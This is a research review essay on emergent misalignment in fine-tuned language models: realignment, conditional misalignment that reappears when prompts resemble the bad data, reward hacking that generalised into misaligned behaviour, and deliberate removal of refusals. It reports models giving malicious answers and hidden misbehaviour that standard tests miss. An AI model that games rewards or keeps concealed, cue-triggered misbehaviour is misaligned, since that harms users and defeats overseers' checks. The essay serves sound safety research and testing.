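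Loss of refusal training can't fully explain the misalignment, because Wang and colleagues also misaligned a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse. Before fine-tuning on the bad data, 7% of its answers counted as misaligned, all in a few narrow areas. Afterwards, it was broadly misaligned, about as badly as the safety-trained version. But the version without refusal training had still learned to be a helpful assistant, so fine-tuning could have removed that behavior.

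Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, offer evidence for both sides. They reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it with both random seeds. Models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more, which they read as a sign of erosion, though they add that such models may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. A model with a high starting score also has more room to drop. Two of their pretrained models, which had no assistant training to erode, also became more misaligned after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, although with only one of the two seeds.

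I think fine-tuning on bad data probably both strengthens harmful characters and weakens the assistant, but the steering results suggest that a weaker assistant isn't enough to cause the misalignment. Asking a pretrained model and its misaligned counterpart the same questions would help show how much of the misalignment comes from weakening the assistant. If the misaligned model gave far more malicious answers, fine-tuning would have done more than return it to its pretrained behavior. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the model's general ability to keep different characters apart also deteriorates. If so, restoring the assistant feature might not repair everything.

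### The effect of answer length

Rao and colleagues tested whether realignment lasts. They used 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. They trained Qwen2.5-14B with LoRA on the risky answers, then on the safe ones, then on the risky ones again. At intervals, they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each.

The first risky round misaligned the model, and 40 safe examples were enough to realign it. The second risky round then had little effect. The safe examples seemed to have removed the misalignment and made the model resistant to further misalignment.

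The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they repeated the experiment with safe answers of about the same length, the second risky round misaligned the model again, so the apparent protection had depended on answer length.

The paper is less clear about what happened to the fast realignment. According to its summary, the effect largely disappeared once the lengths matched, but the caption to the corrected results describes realignment soon after the change. Rao and colleagues don't explain why length matters. Forty long answers contain more text to learn from than forty short ones, which could speed up realignment, but that doesn't obviously explain the resistance that followed.

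Rao and colleagues could have measured savings for misalignment in the corrected experiment by comparing how many examples the two risky rounds needed, but they don't report this comparison.

Their result comes from one model and mainly one dataset, though they mention similar trends with bad medical advice. It doesn't overturn the GPT-4o experiment, which used different data and also found changes in the toxic persona. But Wang and colleagues don't report the lengths of their secure and insecure answers, so the figure of 120 examples may partly reflect a similar difference in length.

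Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, provide better evidence that good data from another field can realign a model. They built 12 datasets by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks, such as giving advice and summarizing. They misaligned models with each dataset and then trained them on good answers from each of the 12. Most combinations brought misalignment close to zero on a broad set of 240 prompts, whichever task had caused it. Each dataset had 4,100 training examples, so this is evidence that realignment is broad, but not that it is fast.

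Realignment looks much less complete on a harder test. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, misaligned three sizes of GPT-4.1 with 800 wrong trivia answers or 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then realigned the models with the same number of good examples from the same field. They tested the models on 320 prompts written to provoke harmful answers, sampling ten answers to each prompt and counting only the worst, on a scale from 0 to 1. The original models averaged 0.07.

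| Models and bad data | Misaligned | Realigned |
|---|---|---|
| All three sizes, wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| All three sizes, insecure code | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Full-size GPT-4.1, wrong trivia | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, insecure code | 0.21 | 0.23 |

The full-size model mostly recovered from training on wrong trivia, but the smallest one didn't recover at all from training on insecure code. Counting only the worst of several answers makes rare failures much more visible. If a model gives a harmful answer one time in 20, there is about a 40% chance that a set of ten answers will include at least one harmful one.

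## Realigned models that still misbehave when prompts resemble the bad data

Realignment can suppress bad behavior without removing it, just as fine-tuning can suppress refusals. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested realigned models on ordinary questions, then changed the prompts to look more like the data that had misaligned the models, and some of the misbehavior came back.

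Conditional misalignment is misbehavior that standard tests miss and that appears when a prompt resembles the bad training data. The misbehavior can extend beyond the subject of that data. For example, a model trained on insecure code can give a malicious answer to a question unrelated to code if the prompt looks like a coding task.

### About ten answers in 2,400

Dubiński and colleagues misaligned GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on insecure code, then realigned it with 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary conversations. The users' messages came from a public Anthropic dataset, and GPT-4.1 wrote helpful and harmless replies. For each amount, they trained three models with different random seeds and asked each model eight harmless questions, repeating every question 100 times.

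The models answered the questions first with no system prompt, then with one that told them to fill in a template and write the answer as a Python string (text inside code). After 10,000 conversations, the models gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test. With the coding prompt, the rate was 0.41%, which the paper describes as ten times the standard rate. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

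The effect is very small. Three models gave 2,400 answers, of which about ten (0.41%) were misaligned, and those came from two of the eight questions. The tenfold ratio is also uncertain, because the paper gives the standard rate as near zero, 0.1% and 0% in different places. At 0.1%, the ratio would be about four. Even the comparison with the original model is not conclusive, because a model with a true rate of 0.41% would give no misaligned answers in 800 tries about 4% of the time.

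Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and also when they used Alpaca instructions for realignment. These replications are more convincing than the number itself. In DeepSeek, some misalignment remained under the coding prompt even after training on about 43,000 conversations. Other coding cues, such as a note that the user is a Python programmer, also raised misalignment in both GPT models.

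Still, the repair removed most of the misalignment even under the coding prompt. GPT-4o models trained on a mixture with 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers 25% of the time under that prompt. If training on insecure code alone had a similar effect, the 10,000 conversations eliminated about 98% of the misaligned answers.

### Mixing good and bad data

Conditional misalignment was far stronger when Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code and the good conversations into a single training set. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the coding prompt, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. Without the prompt, the rate stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mixture with up to 90% insecure code.

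The order of training therefore matters a great deal. The insecure code dataset has about 6,000 examples, so the models repaired with 10,000 conversations had seen proportionally more bad data than the models trained on the 20% mixture. The difference probably arises because a later repair no longer rewards bad code, while training on a mixture keeps rewarding bad answers to coding requests and good answers elsewhere, so the model learns to tell the two apart.

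The cue can be a topic as well as a format. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user said they were bored, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

### Safe in conversation, less safe in agentic tasks

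A result from Anthropic suggests that much more bad behavior can remain after realignment. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models that had learned reward hacking, which means cheating to get the reward for a task, such as a coding problem. This had made the models misaligned more broadly. The researchers then gave them RLHF safety training on prompts that resembled ordinary chats.

Dubiński and colleagues report that after safety training, misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests. On agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task in several steps, up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained. At that rate, the worst among several tests, a model that had misbehaved in 10% of agentic tests before safety training would still misbehave in 7%.

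MacDiarmid and colleagues call this context-dependent misalignment. It is more worrying than the 0.41% in GPT-4o because more of the bad behavior remained, and because agentic work, a normal use of these models, can trigger it without anyone asking for an answer in an odd format.

### The context as a shortcut

In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) explain conditional misalignment as a spurious correlation. They divide a prompt into the situation a user describes and the request itself. In a dataset of bad security advice, every prompt is about security and every answer is bad. If developers add general safety examples, those examples have good answers but never mention security. The model can then use the subject alone, rather than the request, to predict whether to give a bad answer.

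The test used Qwen2.5-7B and bad advice in three fields. The general safety dataset was 20% the size of the bad-advice dataset. Each cell gives two shares of misaligned answers to broad questions, the first without a cue and the second when the question follows a sentence about the user's situation in the field of the bad advice.

| Safety data added | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
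| None | 36.0%, 63.4% | 37.7%, 69.5% | 34.4%, 75.3% |
| General | 1.9%, 18.9% | 2.9%, 41.9% | 5.6%, 58.2% |
| Half of it with copied context | 1.2%, 2.6% | 1.7%, 6.1% | 6.0%, 12.8% |

For the last row, Mai and Kaczér copied sentences about users' situations from the bad dataset and added them to ordinary safety requests, leaving the answers unchanged. This paired the same situations with good answers, and most of the cue's effect disappeared. Simply repeating the safety examples didn't help. Adding sentences from everyday chats worked fairly well, with rates of 6.0%, 15.3% and 22.3% under the cue. Part of the benefit therefore came from having any description of a situation before a request.

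These models received the safety data during the harmful training, so the experiment tested prevention. Still, it suggests that a later repair should include good answers in the same context as the bad ones. The GPT-4o realignment results are consistent with this, since training on secure code reduced insecure coding more than training on health advice did. To test this directly, researchers could realign one copy of a model with secure code and another with ordinary conversations, then compare them under the coding prompt.

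### Relearning the bad behavior

A cue in the prompt can reveal bad behavior that a realigned model still has. Retraining can also reveal traces that no prompt brings out. Rao and colleagues showed that a realigned model could become misaligned again, but not whether this took less training than the first time.

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) gave pretrained models some basic instruction training and then trained them on bad advice for different lengths of time. They then trained them on good advice until the misalignment rate was within three percentage points of its starting level. When they switched back to bad advice, the models that had trained on it longest the first time became misaligned fastest.

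Their theory explains how two models with the same test score can react so differently. For an answer $a$ that is one token long, the model's probabilities can be written as

$$p(a)=s\,p_{+}(a)+(1-s)\,p_{-}(a),$$

where $s$ is the chance of a good answer, $p_+$ describes which good answers the model gives, and $p_-$ describes which bad ones. A behavioral test measures only $s$. Realignment can return $s$ to its old value and still leave $p_-$ changed.

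That change affects later training. In the simplest version of the theory, new data with answers distributed as $q$ push $s$ up or down in proportion to

$$s(1-s)\sum_a\big(p_+(a)-p_-(a)\big)\,q(a).$$

Suppose the new data always contain the same bad answer. If that answer made up 10% of the model's bad answers before the first exposure and 60% after realignment, the sum changes from −0.1 to −0.6. The same data now push the model toward misalignment six times as hard, although the model's test score hasn't changed. The full theory has another term, which doesn't depend on the new data. Huang and colleagues couldn't measure these quantities in a real language model, so their experiments only show that the theory's predictions broadly hold.

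Gemma-2-2B did show a trace of the bad data. After 1,024 steps of training on bad advice and then realignment, the model assigned each token of the bad answers a probability about 20% higher, on average, than it had at the start. Some of this increase could come from the good advice, which presumably shares subjects and wording with the bad.

Good behavior also left a trace. Huang and colleagues reversed the order of the experiment, training models on safe answers, then on unsafe ones until the safety rate returned to its starting level, then on safe ones again. Models with more safety training in the first stage recovered faster in the third. This faster relearning, known as savings, may partly reflect memory of particular answers, because the last stage used the same kind of data as the first. A model can evidently retain both good and bad behavior, and the prompt or a little more training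 can determine which one appears.

### How to test a repaired model

Researchers should test a realigned model on prompts that resemble its bad training data in format and subject. They should give the original model the same prompts, since an odd format can make any model behave strangely. The prompts should also match the task in the bad data, such as tutoring, because Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spreads more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts on the same subject. They tested realignment with a broad set of prompts, which is less likely to reveal a failure tied to one context.

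The test should also include the original bad task. Mai and Kaczér's models looked nearly normal on broad questions after training with general safety data, but still gave misaligned answers to 94 to 99% of requests for advice in the field the bad data covered. A tester who asked only broad questions would have missed this, though it is unsurprising because the models were still being trained on bad advice.

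Detecting rare failures takes many samples. If 0.41% of answers are misaligned, a tester needs about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Results for individual questions also matter, because an average over eight questions can hide a problem that affects only two.

All this assumes the tester knows what the bad data looked like. Someone who downloads a model often doesn't, and the cues can be hard to guess. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. To keep the model from adopting this persona in general, they added the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. This technique, called inoculation prompting, is meant to make the model learn the bad behavior as a response to the instruction.

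Afterwards, most of the models rarely or never called themselves Hitler without a system prompt. They almost always did with the training prompt, and often did with one that meant the opposite, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The test questions also included a formatting instruction from the 90 examples. Results varied widely between training runs, so finding no problem with one model is weak evidence about another trained the same way.

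Dubiński and colleagues suggest making standard tests as broad as possible or using tools that search for unexpected behavior, though they doubt that broader tests would reliably find unknown cues.

### Does this happen to repaired refusals?

The evidence that repaired models still misbehave on prompts resembling the bad data comes from research on emergent misalignment. No one seems to have published an equivalent study of models that lost their refusals and then regained them. *When Safety Routing Breaks* tested its repairs on standard harmful requests. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* removed test questions too similar to the fine-tuning data, which made the test fairer in one respect but made it harder to detect a failure limited to such questions.

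Standard safety tests may be less misleading for models that were fine-tuned on harmful requests, because any harmful request in a test resembles that data. The tests are more likely to miss remaining misbehavior when the fine-tuning data were harmless or gave the model a new identity, because the trigger could then be a format or phrase that the tests don't contain.

One earlier repair was tested on prompts that resembled the bad data. Zheng and colleagues' repaired Llama 2 model refused almost all harmful requests, even when the requests began with the name of its old obedient identity.

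Lyu and colleagues' results are less reassuring. The safety examples they mixed into Llama 2's mathematics training worked much less well against harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems than against ordinary ones. This is close to conditional misalignment, except that it concerns refusals and the fine-tuning data was harmless. However, they included the safety examples in the same training run, and mixing also produced the stronger effect in GPT-4o. Researchers could test whether a later repair leaves the same gap by fine-tuning Llama 2 on the mathematics problems alone, restoring its refusals with a few ordinary safety examples, and then giving it the disguised requests.

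## Whether retained safety lowers the risk from eroded models

Once a model has stopped refusing, any safety it retains lowers the risk only if somebody makes use of that safety. The danger comes from the model's answers. If they help someone write a convincing scam, the victim loses the same amount of money whether the model's safety training is gone or only suppressed.

Retained safety can make eroded models easier to repair. A single training example can restore most refusals within minutes, and a company is more likely to do that than to repeat a developer's safety training. Retained safety can also help with monitoring. A fine-tuned model's activations usually still differ between harmful and harmless requests, even when it answers both, so a monitoring program could read the activations and block answers to harmful requests.

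The argument from monitoring is the weaker of the two. No one seems to have published a test of such a monitor on an eroded model in real use, and false alarms would be a problem because harmful requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 99% of harmful requests but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, about ten of every eleven flagged requests will be harmless. The signal the monitor uses also seems to come largely from pretraining, so it might work just as well on a model that kept nothing from its safety training. A separate classifier that reads only text, such as Llama Guard, doesn't depend on the state of the model.

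The value of easy repair depends on who holds the model.

### A company that erodes safety without knowing it

A company that doesn't know its model has stopped refusing won't repair it, even if the repair would be easy. Fraser and colleagues write that most well-intentioned developers are probably unaware of the loss, though they cite no survey. Han and Takahashi provide indirect evidence from 2,688 public fine-tuned versions of four small open models. They filtered the model cards (the descriptions developers publish with their models) by keyword and had a language model read those that remained. Only 147 cards, about 5% of the total, documented any safety aim or measure, and that count could include cards announcing the removal of refusals. Some companies may test their models without mentioning it.

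The cards are also a poor guide to behavior. Han and Takahashi tested several versions of Llama-3.2-1B on public benchmarks and compared them with Meta's chat model. The table gives the change in points on a scale from 0 to 100. A negative number means the version was less safe than the chat model.

| Version | Safety note on the card | General misuse | Cyber misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Trained on content-safety data | −14.2 | −29.9 |
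| Abliterated | Refusals removed on purpose | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| code-instruct | None | −3.1 | −2.1 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | None | +6.2 | +11.6 |
| Pretrained Llama | Meta's default note | −17.5 | −34.5 |

The version trained on safety data was nearly as unsafe as the pretrained model. In the layer that Han and Takahashi measured, the weights of this version, the coding version and the pretrained model all differed from the chat model's by 18.3%, while the other fine-tuned versions differed by less than 4%. The developers of the safety-data and coding versions probably started from the pretrained model, which had no safety training to retain. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model therefore can't assume it has suppressed safety behavior to reactivate.

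The version without refusals was barely less safe than Meta's, which is suspicious. The likely reason is that Han and Takahashi gave every model a system prompt telling it to refuse unsafe requests. Lyu and colleagues had found that such a prompt can hide lost refusals, so a company that uses the same model without the prompt may see much worse behavior.

A company can't infer from its training data how much safety a model will lose either. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) trained four chat models on harmless data from up to five fields, and 15 of the 16 fine-tuned models refused less than their originals. Training on mathematics lowered the average refusal rate by at most 5.6 points. Training on code lowered it by 0.3 points in Qwen3-4B and by 64.5 points in Llama-3.2-3B.

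General safety tests can miss failures in the company's own field. In one of Seth and colleagues' case studies, a model fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions still refused 87.5% of general harmful requests, down from 91.5%. On prompts that tried to elicit unfair lending, its refusals fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that cited attributes such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. These lending figures are all multiples of 1/24, so the test probably had only 24 prompts. The original model had also failed most of them, so restoring its original safety wouldn't make the model fit for lending. After a repair and some steering, the refusal rate was back at 8.3%, but 83.3% of the answers still showed bias.

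If a company finds the damage, retained safety can help repair it, but the company still has to check the repair. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, and its refusals on one benchmark fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. Adding a safety-related change to the weights took three seconds and raised the rate to 72.0%, with almost no loss of medical accuracy. At full strength, the same edit lowered refusals to 13.5% and medical accuracy to 20.7%, which is worse than guessing among four options. Another repair method reduced a model's score in school mathematics to zero, which a company that measured only refusals would not have noticed.

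Seth and colleagues argue that the company that fine-tuned a model is best placed to test and repair it, because the damage is in that company's copy and not in the developer's release. The law doesn't necessarily require the company to do so. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a model provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples uses far less than that, however much it damages the model's safety behavior. Other rules, such as those on lending or medical products, may still apply to what the company does with the model.

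### A provider that hosts fine-tuning

Retained safety is most useful to a provider that fine-tunes models for its customers. The provider has each fine-tuned model before the customer can use it and can test them all in the same way. It also has the original model, which many repair methods need as a reference.

At least one provider was already running such checks in 2025. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the log listed an evaluation against OpenAI's usage policies after training. The evaluation took about 13 minutes, and OpenAI enabled the model only after it finished. OpenAI evidently also monitored how customers used the models. Partway through their safety tests, the researchers received a warning that OpenAI had flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of the test questions.

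The versions of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on Alpaca were on average safer than the original. But in the 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues, fine-tuning on Alpaca had made GPT-3.5 Turbo much less safe. Although the two studies used different models and tests, the contrast suggests that OpenAI had added safeguards in between. Fraser and colleagues couldn't tell whether these acted during fine-tuning or when the model answered. The log also didn't show what the evaluation tested for, or what would have happened to a model that failed it.

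The fine-tuned models answered fewer harmful requests than the original model, but some of their answers were more abusive than anything it had produced, including a death threat against a voter. Counting only refusals would therefore make the fine-tuned models look safer.

Checking the training data can't replace testing the model. Wang and colleagues point out in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* that tools for detecting toxic content can catch openly harmful examples, but harmless examples that erode safety can pass undetected. A provider that screened only the data would have approved the Alpaca examples that eroded GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety.

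A provider that finds an eroded model must still choose whether to repair it or withhold it until the customer agrees to a repair. Repairing it changes a product the customer has paid for and may make it refuse legitimate requests. Because repair takes little compute, the provider can offer a repaired version within minutes, which makes both choices easier.

### Someone who removes safeguards on purpose

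Retained safety does not restrain someone who downloads an open model and deliberately removes its refusals. That person does not want to repair the model and can undo any repair someone else makes. The danger comes from the model's knowledge, which safety training mostly leaves in place.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimated how much harm the safeguards of open models were holding back. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of many sizes with their safeguards intact and again without them. For each version, they measured the share of dangerous requests it answered and its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge, and multiplied the two:

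$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{compliance} \times \text{accuracy}$$

The original models typically answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests. Without safeguards, they answered up to 95%, and their accuracy hardly changed. In biology, accuracy was about 55% for the smallest Llama model and 85% for the largest.

Suppose compliance is 5% with safeguards and 95% without them. The small model's product then rises from 0.03 to 0.52, and the large model's from 0.04 to 0.81. The two models look almost equally safe with safeguards on, so someone who tests only the released versions would miss how much more the larger model can do once its refusals are gone.

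The product is a rough estimate. Guessing gives 25% accuracy, and choosing the right answer from four is much easier than giving someone usable help. Removing safeguards by fine-tuning also lowered the quality of the models' answers to ordinary questions by 10 to 30 points, although larger models lost less. On the other hand, both model families date from 2024, and newer open models know more.

Few developers seem to have measured this gap for their own models. As of July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open models for dangerous capabilities after removing the safeguards.

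Licenses can forbid the removal of safeguards. For example, Seth and colleagues release their library under a license that prohibits using it to degrade the safety of deployed models. Such terms restrain people who intend to follow them and give a developer grounds for legal action, but they don't physically prevent anyone from removing safeguards.

Accidental erosion can also help people who want to misuse a model. Dombrowski and colleagues describe a well-meaning developer who fine-tunes an open model on harmless data and then publishes it. People who want a model that doesn't refuse can use that one without removing the refusals themselves. Repairing the model before publication would make their task a little harder, but a later repair wouldn't reach copies they had already downloaded.

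### Testing more models or repairing them better

The number of unsafe models left in use depends on both how many are tested and how many of those are repaired. For example, suppose companies have deployed 1,000 fine-tuned models, and 300 of them have eroded safety. If the companies test 40% of those 300 (120 models) and successfully repair 90% of the ones they test (108 models), 192 unsafe models remain in use.

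If $E$ is the number of eroded models, $t$ the share of them that companies test and $r$ the share of tested models that they repair, the number left unsafe is

$$U = E\,(1 - t\,r).$$

| Eroded models tested | Tested models repaired | Left unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90% | 192 |
| 40% | 100% | 180 |
| 80% | 90% | 84 |
| 100% | 90% | 30 |

A perfect repair method would make only 12 more models safe, while doubling the share of models tested would make 108 more safe even with the imperfect method. More generally, raising the testing rate by a percentage point helps more than raising the repair rate by one whenever $r$ is larger than $t$. Research on eroded models has focused mostly on repair, which already works fairly well, and much less on getting people to test their models.

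The formula can also be used to estimate how much retention helps, since easier repair mainly raises $r$. Suppose that, if fine-tuning had removed the safety behavior completely, companies would repair only half of the eroded models they found. With 40% of models tested, 240 would stay unsafe instead of 192, so retention accounts for 48 repaired models. That number would rise to 120 if every model were tested and fall to zero if none were.

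The example gives all models equal weight, but a chatbot with a million users matters more than a model that nobody runs. It also assumes that every test is accurate and that repaired models stay safe, although some repaired models still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad data.

To save on testing, a company might repair every fine-tuned model as a precaution. Researchers have built repairs for this purpose that they prepare once and add to many models. *SafeGene* (2026) reports tests of one such repair on five model families. Fine-tuning had raised the average attack success rate (ASR) from 32.2% to 39.9%. The repair lowered it to 28.4%, and task accuracy stayed at about 90%.

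The results of Han and Takahashi's own repair give less support for skipping testing. The repair changes the weights using a direction from the original chat model, much as SPECTRA does. They applied it to 20 models and calculated an overall score from resistance to general misuse, resistance to cyber misuse, willingness to answer harmless requests, and general ability. The overall score fell in seven of the 20. It rose by 6.1 points in the pretrained Llama model, which had no safety training to restore. They recommend applying the repair without testing only when little is at stake, or as a temporary measure until someone can run the tests.

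### Why it is hard to tell whether a model is safe

More testing helps only if the tests are reliable, and fine-tuned models are harder to test reliably than their originals. Besides measuring the effect of the random seed, Fraser and colleagues tested the same finished models five times each, with some randomness in how the models chose their words. The results generally varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals. One fine-tuned Llama model, asked twice to insult Asian students, rebuked the user the first time and produced a racist attack the second.

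The choice of benchmark can change the result even more. A Llama-3.1-8B model that Seth and colleagues trained on medical data refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained the same Llama model on school mathematics. The trained model was clearly safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another, so a company that ran only one of these tests could honestly report an improvement or a decline, depending on which test it ran.

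Evaluators disagree too. Han and Takahashi used three language models as judges, and all three agreed on only about 22% of the answers. The measured benefit of their repair depended on how they combined the votes. On the small Llama models, resistance to general misuse improved by 8.5 points when the majority decided, 26.6 points when one favorable vote was enough, and 1.2 points when they ignored the judges and searched for stock refusal phrases. With some judges used alone, resistance did not improve or got worse.

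Researchers often do not report this uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of problems in measuring the safety and ability of language models, cites a review that found only 16% of 445 articles about benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Models that have lost skill cause a different problem, because neither "safe" nor "unsafe" describes a model that can no longer hold a conversation. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice science questions, after which it often answered safety questions with a single letter. Llama Guard rated many of these answers as unsafe, even though a lone "C" can't help anyone do harm, and the model's measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. A judge that looked for usable harmful content would have rated the same model safe.

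This could also affect the earlier results from Bach and colleagues. They used Llama Guard on models that had just been trained on medical multiple-choice questions, so some of the responses counted as harmful at that stage may have been incoherent instead.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity alongside safety. Perplexity is high when another language model assigns a text a low probability, and an unusually high value means the safety score may be meaningless. They also suggest rewriting safety tests in the format of the model's task. A model built to answer multiple-choice questions would then be tested on harmful multiple-choice questions, which are closer to what its users could ask.

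Even the effect of longer training is unclear. Fraser and colleagues found that harmfulness rose or stayed high with more passes through the data. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that it generally rose in the first two passes and then fell, but they don't know why. A company should therefore test the exact version it plans to release, since an earlier version from the same training run may behave quite differently.

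Internal measurements don't yet solve these problems. In Han and Takahashi's tests, a version of Qwen3-1.7B trained for programming had a refusal direction almost identical to the original's (a similarity of 0.97) but scored 13.5 points lower on general misuse. Another version, trained to use software tools, had a similarity of only 0.71 but scored 18.5 points higher. A company that chose between them by the similarity of their refusal directions would have picked the version that scored worse on misuse.

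Unreliable tests also reduce the benefit of easy repair. If the tests in the invented example missed a quarter of the eroded models, companies would repair 81 models instead of 108, and 219 would stay unsafe.

### What a risk assessment should record

Ulurmak and Kurban argue that assessors should separately report a model's capability, its behavior and what its developer discloses, instead of combining them into one safety score. Their survey isn't about fine-tuned models, but the argument applies especially well to them, because a single score that gave an eroded model credit for being easy to repair would make it look safer to its users than it is.

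The assessor should first record how the model behaves as deployed, with the system prompt, settings and tools that real users will get, and run the original model under the same conditions. If the safe behavior depends on a system prompt that users can remove, the assessor should also test the model without it. For an open model, the record should include an estimate of what the model can do without safeguards, because some users will remove them.

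The assessor should record ease of repair in a separate entry, the only one in which the difference between suppression and removal matters directly. This entry should be based on an actual repair, because a probe that still detects harmful requests doesn't show that anyone can get the model to refuse them again. The assessor can record how much training or editing the repair took, how the model then behaved on harmful and harmless requests, and whether it kept its other skills.

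The assessor should also record who can change the model's weights and prompts, who would notice a failure, and whether copies are already public. Suppose two companies have the same eroded model, which a three-second edit would repair. One runs it on its own servers and can replace it for all its users the same day. The other has published the weights, so even if it publishes a repaired version, everyone who has downloaded the old one can keep using it.
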